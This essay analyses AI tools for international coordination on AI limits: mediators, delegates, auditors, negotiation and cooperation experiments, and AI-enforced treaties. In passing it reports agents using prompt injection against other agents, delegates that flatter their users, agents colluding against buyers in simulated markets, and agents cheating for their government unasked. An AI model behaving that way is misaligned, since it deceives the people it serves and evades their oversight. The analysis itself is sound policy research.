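AI could also make inspections less intrusive. An AI inspector could examine a secret data centre, answer only the agreed questions and then have its memory wiped, which would ease the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman described. If AI also made monitoring cheaper, agreements could last longer, as they did in Gan's model.

Better forecasts might help governments agree about the danger. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes a hypothetical tool that answers questions with probabilities as good as those of the best human forecasters. If two governments both trusted it, they would at least base their decisions on the same estimate of the risk. But a forecast of low risk could turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, by giving each government a reason to defect even if the other cooperates. A good record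 on ordinary events would also be weak evidence that the tool could predict extinction.

### From private aims to a checked promise

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes separate tools for negotiating, monitoring and settling disputes. Two governments that wanted to limit AI training could combine them as follows:

1. Each government tells its own AI system, called a delegate, what it wants and the least it would accept. The delegate asks questions where the government's wishes are unclear.
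2. The delegates pass this information to a neutral AI mediator, which keeps it from the other side. A trusted third party runs the mediator, or both governments check its code.
3. The mediator searches for agreements that both would like. Each delegate reports back with a proposal and an explanation of the trade-offs, and the governments decide whether to sign.
4. The governments jointly appoint an AI auditor and agree on its questions, such as whether any training run exceeded the limit.
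5. The auditor examines each government's records and asks for anything that seems to be missing. Both governments receive its conclusions, including whether it had enough access and found signs of deception. Its operator then deletes the records.
6. If the governments disagree about a violation, an AI adjudicator gathers evidence from both and explains its decision. Either government can appeal to people.

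Suppose the United States would accept up to 40 inspections of its data centres a year, and China needs at least 25. In ordinary talks both might bluff, with the United States offering 20 and China demanding 50, and then give up. A mediator that knew both limits could propose the midpoint, about 32.

But each government has a reason to mislead the mediator. If the United States claimed it could accept only 30, the midpoint would fall to 27.5. If China meanwhile claimed to need 35, the mediator would find no possible deal. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem has no complete solution if the mediator has to rely on what the parties say, participation is voluntary and nobody subsidises the deal.

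For example, suppose a concession would benefit one government by between 0 and 100 and harm the other by between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Even the best possible mediator could arrange a deal only when the benefit exceeded the harm by at least 25. The mediator would miss about 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals, although these are the least valuable and account for only 16 per cent of the possible gains.

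Forethought acknowledges this limit and hopes to design mediators that parties would rarely benefit from deceiving. An auditor might help more, because it could check a government's claims against its confidential records if the government gave it access.

The full design is not ready for use between states. Forethought says current technology is not secure enough for high-stakes talks, and developers do not know how to make a delegate serve its user's real interests instead of flattering them. AI adjudicators also cannot yet handle conflicting digital evidence about physical events, such as whether a truck delivered chips to a hidden site. Forethought recommends starting with small decisions, such as office temperature, and testing AI arbitrators alongside human ones whose decisions still count.

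### Experiments with mediators and negotiators

The Habermas Machine, an AI system from 2024, writes statements that a divided group might accept and revises them after members object. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the system helped people find common ground better than human mediators did and left groups less divided. Its first statements gave majority and minority opinions fair weight, but the revised ones tended to give the minority too much. That extra weight might be useful in negotiating a treaty that any state can refuse to sign, though the majority could reasonably call it bias.

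In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested a more hostile situation. Each of 164 people played an online seller arguing with a buyer about a basketball jersey, a refund and two angry reviews. With an AI mediator, 47 per cent of the disputes ended without a deal, compared with 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with an untrained human one. These differences could easily be due to chance. The results are consistent with an AI mediator doing anything from lowering the failure rate by 25 percentage points to raising it by 11, compared with having no mediator.

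The AI mediator did reduce the sellers' negative emotions. It also suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for human mediators. But another AI system played the buyer, and the mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue, which governments would probably conceal.

AI can also negotiate for one side. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job. Friendlier agents reached more deals but got less from each one. They still earned more overall when the two sides could trade concessions on several issues. Some agents also benefited from prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message for the other side's AI to follow. A government would be unwise to use an agent with this vulnerability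 in arms talks.

A signed deal may not deliver what it promises. In *TradeWar*, Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) simulated trade talks among six countries and then carried out the agreements. One AI agent reached agreement 75 per cent of the time but had an economic score of only 57.1. Another, which learned from the results of its earlier deals, scored 68.8. Exporters could promise more than they could produce, and a larger share for one supplier left less for the others. Counting signed deals would therefore exaggerate how much AI had helped, just as counting treaties in force exaggerates how well states cooperate.

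### Groups of AI agents

If governments let AI agents deal with one another, the rules may matter more than the agents' intelligence. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games, with instructions to maximise their own points. In the table, 0 per cent is the result when everyone defects and 100 per cent when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that scored best.

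| Rules | Average result | After users switched models |
|---|---|---|
| Single game with no extra rules | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners, with their past moves visible | 23–32% | Not calculated |
| A mediator that players can allow to move for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on each player's moves | 80% | 100% |

Mediators and contracts worked best, but both relied on the experiment's software to carry out the mediator's plan and transfer the payments automatically. States have no such enforcer. Repeated games do not need one, but they cannot deter a breakout that would end the game.

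Other experiments put AI agents in charge of a shared resource, such as a fishery, that collapses if they take too much. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes earlier work in which only a small fraction of models preserved the resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about long-term consequences. Newer models may reason better, but that won't necessarily make them cooperate. Nearly all the modern models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected when they played without extra rules, and they usually explained that defecting was the best move for themselves.

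In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents could propose and vote on their own fishing rules. This raised the survival rate for the whole group by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the benefit disappeared when the fishery could not support all five. A race that only one side can win looks more like the scarce fishery.

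### What governments use AI for

None of these experiments involved states. Governments have so far used AI mainly to prepare for talks and collect opinions. The Star's *Can AI broker peace?* (2026) reports that the US State Department uses AI to translate and summarise documents, and that the United Nations used an AI platform in Libya to gather the views of thousands of citizens. Climate negotiators from nine African countries tried using AI for support at a meeting in Bonn in July 2025.

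Using AI to prepare for negotiations can strengthen one side's position without bringing the two sides closer to agreement. The Russian news site APN reported that in November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, described asking AI to draft a diplomatic agreement and then to revise it to better reflect Russia's position. If Ukraine did the same, the two drafts might end up further apart.

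AI may also give harmful advice. IFIT, an organisation that works on peace negotiations, found in 2025 that all the major language models gave dangerous advice about conflicts. The mediation specialist Jeffrey Seul warned at an event described by Harvard's Belfer Center that AI may oversimplify disputes over sacred values. A mediator that searches for trades can do little for a party that considers the trade itself immoral. The Star concludes that no serious diplomat would rely on AI to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine.

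### How the same tools could do harm

Cooperation can harm people outside the group. Forethought warns that tools for secret coordination could help companies collude or a small group plan a coup. Plotters often fail because somebody informs on them. If a coup needs 20 officers and each has a 10 per cent chance of informing, the chance that nobody informs is only 12 per cent. If a tool for checking one another's loyalty cut each officer's chance of informing to 1 per cent, the chance that nobody informs would rise to 82 per cent.

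AI agents may also collude without explicit instructions. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which agents did so in simulated markets, dividing customers among themselves or otherwise coordinating against buyers. Better ways to make promises are also dangerous, because they make threats more credible. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt fear a race to extort, in which each side tries to be the first to commit to harming anyone who refuses its demands.

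AI could speed up diplomacy, but it may speed up events even more. Mediators often have little time before a conflict becomes harder to resolve, and an IFIT negotiator told WBGO (2025), an American radio station, that AI could make early talks faster. But suppose a treaty on AI would take three years to negotiate. If AI halved that time but tripled the pace of AI research, developers would make as much progress before the treaty was signed as they would have made in four and a half years at the old pace, instead of three.

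Governments may also distrust the tools. Chinese officials could suspect that a mediator built on an American model favours the United States or contains a backdoor for American spies, and American officials would have the same fears about a Chinese one. The two countries could require both an American model and a Chinese model to approve a proposal. This would catch a bias in one model, but not a bias that both had picked up from similar training data.

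### Treaties that AI would enforce

AI might supply the enforcement that treaties lack. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that a government's AI agents follow its instructions except where doing so would break a particular treaty. Without such a rule, AI could make treaties less reliable. An agent might cheat for its government without being told to, and would be less likely than a human official to refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it. The paper cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

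The rule could also make inspections less intrusive. Once inspectors had confirmed that a government's AI agents would refuse to help with a banned project, they would have less need to see what those agents were doing. The rule would make promises to share the benefits of AI more credible for the same reason. But a government could secretly run other agents without the rule, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden data centres. Hackers might disable the rule, and developers cannot yet make AI reliably obey any set of constraints.

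*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers giving AI much more power. Countries with different values could jointly design an AI that represents a compromise between them, and give it the military means to enforce the compromise. They would then not have to trust one another's future leaders. Plan A's AI veto over coups and nuclear launches would be a limited form of this.

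They argue that such an arrangement could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to it. Computers can preserve its goals by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted each year, a majority of five copies would be corrupted in the same year about once in 100,000 years, and a majority of eleven about once in two billion years.

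Preserving the text of a goal is easier than making sure that AI keeps acting on it, because a system that learns may gradually change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest consulting a fresh copy of the original system on important decisions, or taking a majority vote among systems with different experiences. Voting can remove random errors but not an error that every copy shares, such as a mistake in the original design. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain that AI would keep acting on its goals than that information could be preserved.

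They do not claim that permanent arrangements are likely or always desirable. A permanent ban on civilisation-destroying weapons would bring the world much closer to existential security, but a permanent arrangement could also preserve a bad bargain. For example, the United States and China might each take 40 per cent of the resources of space and leave 20 per cent for everyone else. Other countries might eventually force a change in an ordinary treaty, but an AI enforcer could defend those shares for ever. This resembles Caplan's fear of a lasting world tyranny, even if the enforcer had no other powers.

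Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes. Choosing those sources would be difficult. If a simple majority could amend the treaty, a brief change in opinion might end the ban on weapons. If amendments needed unanimous consent, any country that benefited from a mistake could block its correction.

Governments could reduce this danger by making the arrangement permanent in stages. They might have AI strictly enforce a treaty for ten years, then decide whether to renew it for longer. That would make a breakout harder during those years and leave time to discover mistakes. As with other agreements, a known end date would still tempt governments to prepare for a race.

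### Whether the tools would arrive in time

The order in which new capabilities appear could decide whether any of this helps. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that during rapid progress, a small delay or speed-up could determine whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses. Extra work on the most profitable tools may bring them forward by only weeks or months, because companies will soon develop them anyway. Neglected tools could arrive many months or even years sooner. Researchers could collect training data, create tests for AI negotiators and prepare institutions to use them. They wouldn't need anyone else's consent, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires broad agreement.

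Adopting such tools may take longer than inventing them, and Forethought expects diplomats to adopt them more slowly than businesses. In Plan A's story, the United States and China reach their deal in 2029. If a reliable AI mediator appeared in 2028 but governments needed three years to test and trust it, they could not use it until 2031. Even if it appeared in 2027, they could not use it until 2030. If officials had already spent two years practising with weaker versions, they might be ready in time for the deal.

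The AI tools that require the least trust could help soonest. Officials can check a translation or reject a proposed compromise, so they can use AI for these tasks even if it makes mistakes. An AI auditor requires more trust because neither government can see all the evidence behind its report.

An AI that could impose a treaty by force would have to be aligned, and the main reason to agree on early limits is that nobody yet knows how to align such a system. States therefore cannot count on AI to enforce those limits. They would have to rely on inspections and ordinary penalties, with help from whatever simpler tools they had tested by then.

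If researchers later solved alignment, AI enforcement could help control nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and competition in space. But it would still need the consent of the most powerful governments. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to accept an enforcer it could not overrule.
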